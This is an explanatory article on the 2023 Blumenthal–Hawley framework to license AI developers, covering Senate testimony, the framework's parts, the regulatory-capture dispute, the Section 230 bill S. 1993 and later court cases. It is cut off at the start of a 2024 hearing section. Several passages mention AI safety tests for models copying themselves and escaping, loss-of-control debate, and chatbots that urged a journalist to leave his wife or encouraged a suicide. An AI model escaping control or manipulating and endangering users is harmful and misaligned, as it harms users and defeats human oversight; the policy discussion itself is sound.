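# The Blumenthal–Hawley Framework for a U.S. AI Act and Its Plan to License AI Developers

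## How Senate hearings in 2023 led to a proposal to license AI developers

The Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act is a one-page outline for a federal law on artificial intelligence. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, announced it on 8 September 2023 without any bill text. They wanted companies that build advanced or high-risk AI to obtain a licence from an independent oversight body. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the outline also covered legal accountability for harm, national security, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children. Blumenthal called it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI protections in a statement quoted in Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

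In 2023, Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. A subcommittee can hold hearings, question witnesses under oath and develop proposals, but it cannot make law. A bill normally has to clear the full committee, pass the Senate and the House of Representatives, and then be signed by the president. The two senators built their framework from the growing record of testimony at the subcommittee's hearings.

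The testimony refers to three legal concepts: licensing, registration and Section 230. Under licensing, a company needs a permit to develop or release a product, and an authority can refuse or withdraw that permit. Senator Lindsey Graham gave the example of nuclear power plants, which cannot be built without a license. Registration only requires a company to give the authority information, and the company does not need permission to go ahead. Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects online services from liability for content that other people supply, so someone slandered on a social network can sue the author but usually not the network. In 2023, it was unsettled whether this protection covered text that a chatbot generates.

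### The hearing of 16 May 2023

The subcommittee held "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence" less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The witnesses were Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI systems. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation, according to a rush transcript published the same day (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

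Altman described his licensing proposal most fully when Senator John Kennedy told the witnesses to imagine themselves king or queen for a day and name specific rules. He proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. Before release, a model would have to pass safety tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts would audit the results, so that the company and the agency would not be the only judges of whether a model met the safety standards.

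The plan depends heavily on where the threshold lies, and Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman to define it. Altman replied that the easiest way was to measure the computing power that goes into a model, though the number would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a list of abilities, which is harder to write but more accurate, and offhand he suggested two, the ability to manipulate what people believe or do and the ability to help create novel biological agents. Less capable models would not need a license, because he did not want to hold back start-ups, open-source projects or individual researchers.

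Altman also said that the models of 2023 did not need licensing. When Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that anyone could license so vast a field, he answered that he had in mind the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed human abilities in every area. This fits poorly with his first example, because he had told Hawley earlier in the hearing that the power of these models to persuade and manipulate was already among his greatest concerns, with an election a year away.

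Montgomery, of IBM, argued for what the company calls precision regulation, under which Congress would govern particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The law would define high-risk uses and apply the strictest duties to them, including assessments of how systems perform on tests for bias. People would also have to be told when they were dealing with a machine. She cited with approval the European Union's AI Act, then still in draft, which sorts systems by risk in a similar way. When Graham asked whether the country should have an agency for the technology, she said she did not think so, because existing regulators had authority in their own fields and she did not want to slow action on present harms.

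Her position was softer than that exchange suggests. On licences for AI tools, she said "some of them potentially, yes", and when Senator Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine the need for a specialised, nimble agency, she answered "absolutely". Senator Christopher Coons objected that the existing regulators lacked money and legal powers. Hirono made the more fundamental objection that the same model will write a joke or material for election fraud on request, so a rule about uses does little to help a regulator control the model itself.

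Marcus wanted AI systems to be reviewed before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews new medicines. A developer would make a safety case, an argument that a system's benefits outweigh its harms, and qualified outside scientists would judge it. He thought the number of people a system would reach should trigger the review. Before a company introduces something to a hundred million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". The reviewing agency would continue to monitor products after release and could recall them.

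Marcus thought the United States probably needed a cabinet-level organisation to oversee AI, because the risks were numerous and required technical expertise to address. He also wanted an international agency. He argued that companies had a selfish reason to support one, since without common rules they might have to train separate, expensive models for some 190 countries. He admitted that the question of how such an agency would get its authority was beyond his expertise. Altman backed the idea, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent and suggesting that the United States could use its influence over the supply of AI chips to help bring it about.

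Marcus also gave two loose forecasts. He said AGI was "maybe" fifty years away, which would mean the 2070s, and that AI capable of much greater self-improvement could come in two years or in twenty. The two-year mark passed in May 2025. AI companies have since begun using their models to write code and run experiments for the next generation. People still direct the work, but at least a partial form of what he described arrived near the early end of his range.

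Hawley doubted the idea of an agency. Agencies, he said, "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", a problem known as regulatory capture. Marcus had already warned of a version in which heavy rules keep out small companies and change little else, and critics soon made the same charge against Altman's plan. Hawley asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He had in mind a federal right of action that would let anyone harmed by generative AI sue, individually or in a class action. Altman replied that he thought people could sue already. Marcus objected that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps, for instance when someone mass-produces misinformation. Hawley answered that the threat of a lawsuit is a powerful tool even before a court rules.

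Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, also had doubts. He told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but that if they lacked money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around 'em".

### The hearing of 25 July 2023

Ten weeks later, Blumenthal had concluded that the country needed some kind of regulatory agency, one that would also invest in research on countermeasures. He said so at the start of the hearing "Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation", according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He welcomed the voluntary safety commitments that seven AI companies had just made at the White House, but called them unenforceable. He and Hawley had already introduced a bill to keep Section 230 from shielding AI companies. He then listed further rules on which he saw the two parties converging, starting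 with a licensing regime for companies engaged in high-risk AI development. The hearing was meant to supply the specifics.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described the most concrete danger. His company had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether language models could help someone make a biological weapon. Some steps in making one require knowledge that people can't find in textbooks or through Google, which is one of the things holding attackers back. The models of 2023 could fill in some of those steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei said there was a substantial risk that models would be able to fill in all of them within two to three years.

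The estimate was an extrapolation. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, roughly measured the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed, and the efficiency of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two to five times a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these rates amount to growth of about six to twenty times a year. These inputs do not by themselves show when a model will master a given laboratory step. The biological findings that might have helped show this stayed mostly private. Amodei described them "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a closed briefing.

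Before the hearing ended, he estimated that the danger would arrive in 2025 or 2026, with some chance of 2024. In May 2025, within that window, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help a person with basic technical training who was trying to make such a weapon. The safeguards were a precaution, and Anthropic had not found that the model could supply every missing piece.

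Amodei proposed a system of testing and auditing. Developers would test new and more powerful models at regular checkpoints during training and again before release, and the law would forbid the release of any model that failed. The tests would first cover biological, cyber and radiological misuse, and tests for bias, privacy or a system's capacity to escape control could be added. He accepted that such standards might slow AI development substantially. He also told the senators that the science of testing was in its infancy, and that without better measurement any regulatory apparatus would become a rubber stamp. In his written statement, he proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, oversee the process. At the hearing he said he was "very agnostic" about whether a new or existing agency did this, provided it happened fast.

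Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that AI would need its own regulator if it was going to produce most of the country's economic output. He endorsed a national agency, licensing, and third-party testing. He also proposed that if a system broke set rules after release, for example by defaming real people or helping terrorists build biological weapons, it would have to come off the market until its maker could demonstrate that it would never do so again.

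This puts the burden of proof on the developer when it wants to return a system to the market. Russell argued that no public agency could match the companies' research because, by the figures he had seen, about $10 billion a month was going into AGI start-ups, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. He thought the threat of a recall that might put a company out of business would push it to spend its own money on understanding its systems. In the longer run, he hoped developers would build AI they could prove safe, which the law could then require. He compared this to the nuclear industry, where designers had to demonstrate that a plant met a limit on major core accidents. That limit, he said, had tightened from one in ten thousand years to one in ten million.

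Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, argued that governments should limit who can use powerful AI systems and set the duties that come with access. He called for licences for people and organisations, independent audits, and restrictions on systems with unacceptable levels of risk. On his website he went further and wrote of banning powerful systems that are "not convincingly safe". At the hearing he also urged government to act against further public releases of large pretrained models, since a bad actor can cheaply adapt one to a new purpose. Amodei shared the worry about future models, though he thought the risks from those already public were relatively limited.

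Bengio thought no regulation would stop everyone, so he wanted as much spent on safety as on making AI more capable. Some of the safety money would pay for several secure laboratories to work on defences against rogue AI under multilateral oversight, perhaps starting with the G7 countries. He wanted several so that if one of the governments stopped being democratic, it would not be the only one controlling a superhuman system. He thought basic safety rules would have to be negotiated with a wider group of countries, including China, and that a single American agency would give the United States one voice in those talks. He guessed that the right regulation might cut the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of a hundred, but did not explain to the senators how he arrived at that figure. He said human-level AI could come within a few years or a few decades, and he worried that it might take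 only five years, until July 2028.

In the second round of questions, Blumenthal echoed Hawley's complaint that agencies often become captive to the industries they oversee, and said that a private right to sue is a good check on this. He noted for the record that the witnesses were nodding. Licensing and private lawsuits had looked like rival plans in May, but the two senators put both into the framework six weeks later.

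### Where the six witnesses differed

| Witness | A new agency? | What should trigger regulation? | Approval before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Yes, with power to grant and revoke licences | A model's capabilities, or computing power as a simpler stand-in | Yes, for models above the threshold |
| Montgomery | No at first; later open to a specialised one | High-risk uses | No general rule; licences "potentially" for some tools |
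| Marcus | Yes, at cabinet level, plus an international one | Release on a very large scale | Yes, after outside review of a safety case |
| Amodei | No preference; suggested NIST | New and more powerful models | Yes, after passing safety tests |
| Russell | Yes | Licensing in general; recall for set unacceptable behaviours | Yes, through licensing and testing, with recall as a further check |
| Bengio | Yes, a single one | Powerful systems, judged by access, alignment, capability and scope of action | Yes, with licences for developers |

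The witnesses nearly agreed in the first and last columns, partly because neither panel included an opponent of federal rules. A drafter would have had trouble with the middle column. A threshold of computing power is easy to measure but goes out of date. A list of risky uses does not solve the problem Hirono raised, that the same model serves all of them. A trigger based on the number of users, like Marcus's hundred million, would miss the danger Amodei described, which a single user could cause.

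## What the September 2023 framework proposed, and the dispute over licensing

The senators put licensing first. In the text that Senator Blumenthal's office published, the licensing rules would cover companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as OpenAI's GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. Witnesses had disagreed over whether a model's abilities or its uses should trigger regulation, and the senators used both criteria.

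A licence would depend on four programs that the developer has to maintain:

- risk management, which means finding and reducing the ways a model could do harm
- testing before deployment
- data governance, or control over the data a company collects and trains on
- reporting of adverse incidents

The senators named these programs without defining them, so the explanations here follow ordinary usage. Companies would also have to register information about their models.

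An independent oversight body would run the licensing system. It could audit companies that seek licences, and it would report on technical developments and on economic effects such as changes in employment. Both senators had been state attorneys general, and they suggested that Congress consider letting those officials enforce the law too. The body's staff would work under strong conflict-of-interest rules meant to limit regulatory capture and the "revolving door" between regulators and industry.

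The framework requires developers to have a testing program, but it does not require models to pass the tests, a rule that two witnesses, Altman and Amodei, had proposed. It mentions audits only of companies "seeking licenses", so it is unclear whether the licensing body could inspect a company that already held one.

### The other four parts

The second part deals with liability. The oversight body could take enforcement action against AI companies, and injured people could sue them, when a model breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused another harm that courts recognise. Congress would clarify that Section 230 does not apply to AI, which the senators were already pursuing in a separate bill. They also wanted to ban nonconsensual explicit deepfakes of real people, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and election interference.

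The senators proposed export controls and sanctions to limit the transfer of advanced models, chips and related equipment to China, Russia, other adversaries, and countries that commit gross human rights violations. The Biden administration had restricted sales of some high-performance chips to China since October 2022, so extending controls to models was the larger step.

The framework's transparency section would require developers to tell users and business customers the essential facts about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and to give independent researchers the data needed to evaluate its performance. People would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, and providers would have to watermark deepfakes or label them by other technical means. The oversight body would run a public database of models and systems that also records significant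 incidents and failures that cause harm.

The last part would protect consumers and children. Companies that use AI in high-risk or consequential situations would have to install "safety brakes", including notice to people when AI is being used to make a decision about them and a right to human review. Read literally, the framework's wording gives the right to review to the company, though the senators plainly meant the person affected. Consumers would control how AI systems use their personal data. For children, the framework calls for "strict limits" on generative AI but does not specify them.

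### What a company would not have known

The heading of the framework's first part refers to a licensing regime, but the first sentence under it only requires companies to "register", which involves no permission. Registration was probably meant as the first step towards a licence, since the next sentence sets conditions for licences. The law firm Crowell & Moring read it that way, writing on the legal site Conventus Law that companies would register "and pursue a license". A bill would have needed to settle the point, because lawyers treat registration and licensing as different tools. Guha and colleagues, in an article cited in *From Principles to Rules* (2024), assessed disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as four separate options.

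The framework clearly covers models of GPT-4's class. Under it, a company planning such a model in late 2023 would have had to register, set up the four programs and accept an audit. On release, it would have had to give disclosures to users, customers and researchers, and afterwards it would have had to report serious incidents.

A company would not know whether to apply for a licence before training a model or before releasing it. If the licence covers training, the company needs permission before it spends the money, which Altman said was more than $100 million for GPT-4. If the licence covers only release, the company can train the model and use it internally first. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) explained that the difference matters because thieves could steal a model before its release, and because companies often use models internally or test them on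 paid workers well before the public sees them. They therefore suggested that a development licence might supplement a deployment licence. They pointed out that the United States already requires special certificates for experimental aircraft, and registration and inspections for most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens.

Suppose the tests show that the model gives a novice some help with making a pathogen. The company could not tell whether this result would block a licence, because the framework lists no grounds for refusing one. It also lists no grounds for revoking a licence, and it sets no deadline for a decision and no procedure for appeal. If the company released the model without a licence, the oversight body could presumably act against it, but the framework specifies no fine or other penalty.

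The company might also want to publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which anyone could then download and run. It could not recall those copies or reliably learn about incidents involving them. The licensing section does not mention open-weight models. The export section may affect them indirectly, because people in China could download the weights too. A strict reading of the limit on transferring advanced models to China could rule out open release altogether, though nothing in the text suggests the senators had decided to do that.

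A smaller competitor would have trouble telling whether its model counted as "sophisticated". The framework set no numerical threshold, and the senators did not adopt one based on computing power until their 2025 bill. The framework's example, GPT-4, was a poor substitute. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that it described as competitive with GPT-4, so within a year the example would have either covered freely available models or needed replacing. CSET's response to the framework raised a more basic problem, arguing that before anyone can license AI developers, lawmakers have to define the safety, responsibility and harm they want those companies to address.

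### The hearing of 12 September 2023

Four days after the announcement, the subcommittee discussed the framework with three witnesses at a hearing titled "Oversight of A.I.: Legislating on Artificial Intelligence". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Blumenthal said that he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship" and wanted criticism, and that he hoped for legislation by the end of the year. He asked the witnesses whether the licensing regime would be enough and what powers the oversight body needed.

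Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, gave the framework its strongest endorsement. He called licensing "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" but said it would not be sufficient for everything. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, would still approve new drugs and would need its own ability to assess AI. His written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (Smith, 2023), proposed that developers of the most capable models meet set safety objectives before release, and said they might also have to notify the government before large training runs. It also called for licensees and regulators to share information, and for friendly countries to recognise one another's safety approvals, as they do for aircraft.

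Smith also praised the framework for its safety brakes. The senators had used the term for notice and human review, but Smith meant controls on AI that runs critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Regulators would decide which systems were covered, and developers would have to build in a way to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. Operators would test the brakes regularly and prove that people remained in control. These systems could run only in licensed data centres, which would provide another way to stop them.

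Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether the licence would be to train a model, to sell access to it, or to use it. Smith replied, "mostly I would say it should be a license to deploy". He compared a future GPT-12 to a new Boeing aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies before an airline can fly it. The model's developer would need the licence, but a company that built a product on the model would not. He added that developers might have to tell an authority when a training run began and ended.

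Ossoff also asked whether the law should cover the most powerful models of the moment or every model above a fixed level of ability. Smith had no formula, but he imagined an academic building an open-source model that does only four things well, including helping to create a new virus. A rule based on size would miss it, while one strict enough to cover it might also cover many harmless projects. He did not want licences to be so hard to get that only a few big companies could have them.

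William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, preferred to regulate uses of AI. Dally (2023) wrote in *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA* that AI services in high-risk sectors "should be subject to licensing requirements", as driving, medicine and banking already are. At the hearing he said instead that they "could be", and only "when necessary". He told Ossoff that the parameters of even very large models fit on a USB drive and that people can train models anywhere in the world. He argued that developers would go elsewhere if the United States made models hard to create. Nvidia had an obvious interest in this conclusion because it sold the chips most of those developers relied on, but his point about portability still holds.

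Dally's case was weaker on loss of control. He called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence "science fiction" because a program can affect only what its outputs are connected to, and people can keep a human between the program and those connections. Developers have since connected models to web browsers, code and company systems so that the models can carry out long tasks without approval at each step, and companies often choose not to keep a human in the loop. Dally also wrote that frontier models may have unexpected abilities that are hard to detect, which is a reason to examine the model itself and not only its declared use.

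Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought that much of AI policy consisted of half measures, necessary steps that leave the business model and its financial incentives alone but give lawmakers the impression that they have done enough. His list in Hartzog (2023), *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, included audits, assessments and certifications, which he said industry had turned into box-checking. The four programs behind the proposed licence are open to this criticism, particularly without a requirement to pass any test. But he commended the senators for combining several tools, including liability, which he considered essential.

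Hartzog wanted AI companies to owe legal duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality to the people who trust them and whose data they hold. He wanted outright bans on the most dangerous uses, and at the hearing he named emotion recognition, biometric surveillance in public spaces, predictive policing and social scoring. He disagreed directly with the framework on facial recognition, which it gave as an example of a high-risk use. The senators would have licensed developers of the technology, while Hartzog said there was no world in which it should be considered safe.

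Hartzog also saw a limit to enforcement. When Ossoff asked how anyone could police a small, dangerous model on an offline device, Hartzog answered that perfect control would take an unprecedented level of surveillance and would still be impossible. Licensing is much less effective against copies of a model that have already spread than against a company with an address and a data centre.

Hawley spent much of his time asking about children. He pressed Smith to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's Bing chatbot from 13, saying, "I don't want 13-year-olds to be your guinea pig." Smith would not commit to a new age, arguing that a chatbot could help an eighth-grader with algebra. When Hawley asked why parents should trust Microsoft, Smith said he was not asking for trust, and that this was the reason for a licensing obligation. Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed. Senator John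 Kennedy doubted that one would come soon. He thought the Senate was not nearly ready to write a bill that "looks like somebody designed it on purpose", and expected small steps.

### Would licences protect the public or the largest companies?

Microsoft's enthusiasm strengthened the suspicion of regulatory capture that Hawley himself had voiced in May. Critics of licensing feared that capture would happen in several ways.

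One objection to licensing was its cost. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily pay for audits, testing staff and lawyers, while a start-up has to take the money from building its product. A regulator could also ask developers of open models to monitor or withdraw products they no longer control. If these developers could not get licences, the largest companies' closed models would lose some of their cheapest competition. Smith himself told Congress to consider the effect on open-source models.

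His plan for data centres would require developers of highly capable models to use licensed cloud infrastructure. The rule was reasonable and might make models harder to steal or misuse, but it would also steer customers towards companies that could afford the required security. That could help Microsoft, which proposed the rule and was already one of the largest sellers of cloud infrastructure and a major investor in OpenAI.

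Companies can also influence a regulator more subtly, through their expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who know they lack technical knowledge turn to those who have it, who in AI are often the dominant companies. The regulator can then come to see the problem as the companies do without anyone taking a bribe. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that lawyers, universities, media companies and health-care businesses could also press a central regulator to protect them from competition by AI. But it concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulation as a barrier to competitors in recent decades, which weakens the simplest charge, that AI companies want regulation in order to keep competitors out.

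Defenders of licensing acknowledged the danger. Anderljung and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wrote that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulator has enough expertise. Their main answer was to limit licensing to the highest-risk AI, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate. They thought that licensing the systems of 2023 could be excessive. A start-up with an ordinary product would not need a licence, and smaller companies that did need one could get subsidies to cover the cost.

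To keep a regulator independent, Anderljung and colleagues also suggested involving many interest groups in writing the rules, taking advice from independent experts, rotating staff between posts, and making officials wait before taking jobs with companies they had overseen. The framework's conflict-of-interest clause is a similar measure.

Defenders of licensing also argued that governments already require permission to fly airliners, sell medicines, generate power and run banks, and that these industries still exist and innovate. But aviation also shows that a licensing authority that depends on a company's own engineers can approve a dangerous product. Blumenthal cited Boeing's 737 MAX at the hearing because, after it crashed, airlines around the world looked to the United States to approve the redesign. The FAA had also certified the original design, after delegating much of the work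 to Boeing, and two crashes killed 346 people. An AI regulator would start with less expertise than the FAA had.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. The experts' main concern was that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none at all. A small set of interviews cannot measure how often this happens, but it gives a reason to look for capture even where governments do not issue licences. The forum post *reverse regulatory capture* describes a related tactic, in which companies warn of capture in order to stop regulation. Wei and colleagues recommend remedies that go well beyond rules for a regulator's staff, including independent funding for research and more technical expertise in government and civil society.

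Much of the dispute depended on the threshold for requiring a license. Many of the complaints about start-ups and open models would have been valid under a low threshold but not a high one. The senators had not set a threshold, so each side could argue against the version it feared.

Altman moved away from supporting government approval. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from state AI laws. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing that May, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman how harmful a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would be, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". Cruz had described something broader than the licence for highly capable models that Altman proposed in 2023, so the two answers do not strictly contradict each other. Still, Altman had done more than any other executive to put licensing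 before the subcommittee, and he was now warning the Senate about prior approval. This change is hard to reconcile with the theory that OpenAI was set on using licences to shut out its rivals, and is closer to what the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared.

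## Why no comprehensive bill followed in 2023 and 2024

Blumenthal had hoped for detailed legislation by the end of 2023, but neither he nor Hawley introduced a bill to enact the whole framework before the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025. They therefore never had to fill the gaps in its licensing plan. They had already drafted one part, the clause on Section 230, and introduced it in June 2023 as the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993).

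### What S. 1993 would have changed

The U.S. Senate's *S. 1993* (2023) was two sentences long. The first would remove an online service's Section 230 protection if the conduct behind a lawsuit or criminal charge "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by that service. The second defined generative AI as a system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from a person's input. The bill creates no new right to sue, although Axios' *First look* reported that it would also allow people to sue AI companies. It only removes a defence, so an injured person would still need a claim under another law, such as defamation.

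Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a user that a local teacher has a conviction for fraud. If she sues the chatbot's maker, the company might argue that Section 230 applies because its model only reassembled what other people had written. R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* made roughly this argument, comparing ChatGPT's answers to the snippets under Google's search results, which courts have protected. S. 1993, whose sponsors had this kind of case in mind, would have ruled the argument out. The teacher would still have to prove the rest of her case, including that someone else read the statement and that the company was at fault.

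Suppose a man writes the same lie himself, uses a social network's AI tool to fix his grammar, and posts it there. Today Section 230 would normally protect the network. Under S. 1993, the woman he lied about could argue that the network had lost its protection by providing generative AI for the post, even if the tool had only corrected a comma. The bill did not require that the AI had contributed to the lie.

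Critics concentrated on this second kind of case. On 11 December 2023, the think tank TechFreedom and a coalition ranging from the American Civil Liberties Union to the conservative group Americans for Prosperity wrote to the Senate's leaders. Their letter, available as R Street Institute's *S. 1993 Coalition Letter* (2023), gives the example of a musician who writes libellous lyrics and has an AI tool sing them. The toolmaker could be sued even though the musician wrote every word. The signatories also pointed out that the bill removed protection from services but not from users, so someone who got ChatGPT to write a libel and then reposted it might keep his immunity while OpenAI lost its own.

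The coalition exaggerated when it warned that almost any website using AI would become liable for virtually everything its users posted. The conduct behind a claim would still have had to involve generative AI, and a court might well have excluded a tool that nobody had used on the post. But the website would have had to argue this in court, and Section 230 is valuable to websites largely because it ends such cases early. Limiting the bill to material the AI itself had generated would have answered most of the criticism.

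### The blocked vote of 13 December 2023

Two days after the letter, Hawley asked the Senate to pass S. 1993 by unanimous consent. He said the bill contained no regulation and would only let parents sue technology companies on the same terms as any other company. According to the exchange transcribed in Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill*, he cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had told a journalist that he did not love his wife and should leave her, and another chatbot that had encouraged a man who then killed himself.

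Techdirt, which opposed the bill, questioned whether either example would support a lawsuit. The journalist had no obvious claim against Microsoft, with or without Section 230, but the objection is weaker for the suicide, because bereaved families have since sued chatbot companies for wrongful death.

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked S. 1993 by objecting to it. He was the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, which had jurisdiction over the bill, and he complained that the committee had not debated it, amended it or heard testimony about it. He contrasted it with a 2017 bill that narrowed Section 230 for websites profiting from sex trafficking, which had gone through committee and gathered 70 co-sponsors.

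Cruz also worried about keeping the American lead over China. He said investors had put more than $38 billion into American AI start-ups that year, over fourteen times as much as into Chinese ones. He agreed that Section 230 was too broad, but he wanted companies to lose its protection when they censored their users.

Hawley reminded Cruz that Cruz had once suggested dealing with the big technology companies by letting people sue them, and asked why AI would be different. Cruz answered that he still liked liability but wanted it targeted, and that he did not want trial lawyers to "sue the living daylights out of every technology company". This is a judgement about which industry the country can safely burden, and Cruz gave no legal reason to treat a chatbot more gently than a social network.

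His complaint about procedure was stronger. The bill had the kind of drafting problem that committees are meant to fix, but it had been in committee for six months without a hearing. Cruz offered to work with Hawley on it, and Hawley was still arguing for it in early 2024, but the Commerce Committee never took it up. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists the bill's June 2023 referral to that committee as the last action.

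### What courts have decided since

Courts have yet to decide the legal question behind S. 1993, which is whether Section 230 covers products that rely on generative AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring called this "an issue of first impression" in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (August 2026). AI companies have not been eager to test it. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, had not raised Section 230 in a lawsuit over its product, and a commentator told Fortune (2025) that he took this as a sign that companies doubted the defence would work.

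Two defamation cases resemble the teacher's first lawsuit, and Section 230 was not the deciding issue in either. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a case about false statements by ChatGPT. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that the court relied on OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors and on ChatGPT's warnings to users, which meant no reasonable person would take its output as fact.

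In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google proceed (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams 2026). Starbuck alleges that Google's AI falsely told people he had been accused of sexual assault and had taken part in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Google argued that he had not adequately alleged who read the statements, that the company acted with malice, or that he suffered damage. Google assumed for this motion that AI output can be defamatory, and the opinion does not discuss Section 230. Altman told Hawley in May 2023 that he thought people could already sue, and so far he has been largely right, but another company could still raise Section 230 as a defence in a later case.

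A third case, *Bouck v. Meta*, is closer to the man with the grammar tool. Investors who had lost money in a stock scam sued Meta, alleging that the scammers had used its generative AI to produce text and images for their advertisements. In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to apply Section 230 because, as alleged, Meta's tool had written some of the false statements. On the same day he applied it in a companion case, where the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread such advertisements. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the judge dismissed *Bouck* in June because federal securities law barred the claims.

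The judge asked whether the AI helped to create the falsehood, a limit that S. 1993 lacked. One trial judge's reading of a complaint does not bind other courts. The case also concerned an advertising tool, so a chatbot company could still argue that its product is different.

### Schumer's forums and roadmap

Cruz had blocked only a shortcut. A bill could still pass through committee and get an ordinary vote, but that required Senate floor time, which the majority leader largely controls. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader and a Democrat from New York, had his own AI project.

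In June 2023 Schumer announced the SAFE Innovation framework, which set out broad aims for AI law: security, accountability, protection of democratic foundations, and explainability, with innovation as the overriding goal. It did not propose a licence or name a regulator. To turn the aims into policy, he and Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young held the AI Insight Forums, nine private meetings with invited guests, between September and December.

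Schumer thought ordinary hearings would not work for AI. Senators question witnesses for about five minutes each, often on unrelated subjects, and he feared the technology would have changed by the time they agreed on anything. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2023), he wrote that his AI Insight Forums would build on the committees' work by "supercharging the Senate's typical process". In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Senate's First AI Insight Forum*, he said he wanted people from business, civil rights, defence, research, labour and the arts "all together, in one room".

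The first forum took place on 13 September 2023, the day after Blumenthal and Hawley questioned Microsoft's president in public. The guests included Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Hawley refused to go in and called the event "a giant cocktail party" for Big Tech, The Washington Times (2023) reported. According to Communications Daily (2023), he said Schumer had asked the "biggest monopolists in the world" to tell Congress how to help them make more money. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat in Schumer's leadership team, told the Washington Examiner (*Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*) that if billionaires wanted to lobby for rules that protected their near-monopolies, they could do it in public.

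The complaint about secrecy was better founded than the complaint about the guests. Five of the nine witnesses at the subcommittee's own AI hearings in 2023 worked for technology companies, but anyone can read their testimony and compare it with what they say later. Some of the forums were also lopsided. At the national security forum, only two of the 21 attendees came from civil society groups and one from a labour union, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, which judged it perhaps the least balanced of the nine forums.

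Schumer's group published its conclusions as a roadmap on 15 May 2024. It recommended raising federal spending on non-military AI research to at least $32 billion a year and left most of the bill-writing to the committees, as National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away* reported. The four senators also asked committees to work out when the law should require a model to be evaluated before release, which was their closest recommendation to licensing. Blumenthal and Hawley had partly answered that question eight months earlier by proposing a licence that depended on a testing program.

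The committees now had less than eight months left, including a presidential election, and any bill would also have had to pass the Republican-controlled House. Schumer's method probably caused delay, since the forums took up the autumn in which Blumenthal had hoped to legislate. It was not the only cause, because the framework's sponsors never gave Schumer a bill to schedule.

### The hearing of 17 September 2024

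A year after the framework, the subcommittee was still collecting testimony. "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives" was its sixth AI hearing of that Congress, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from Senator Blumenthal's office. This time the senators invited former insiders from the companies.

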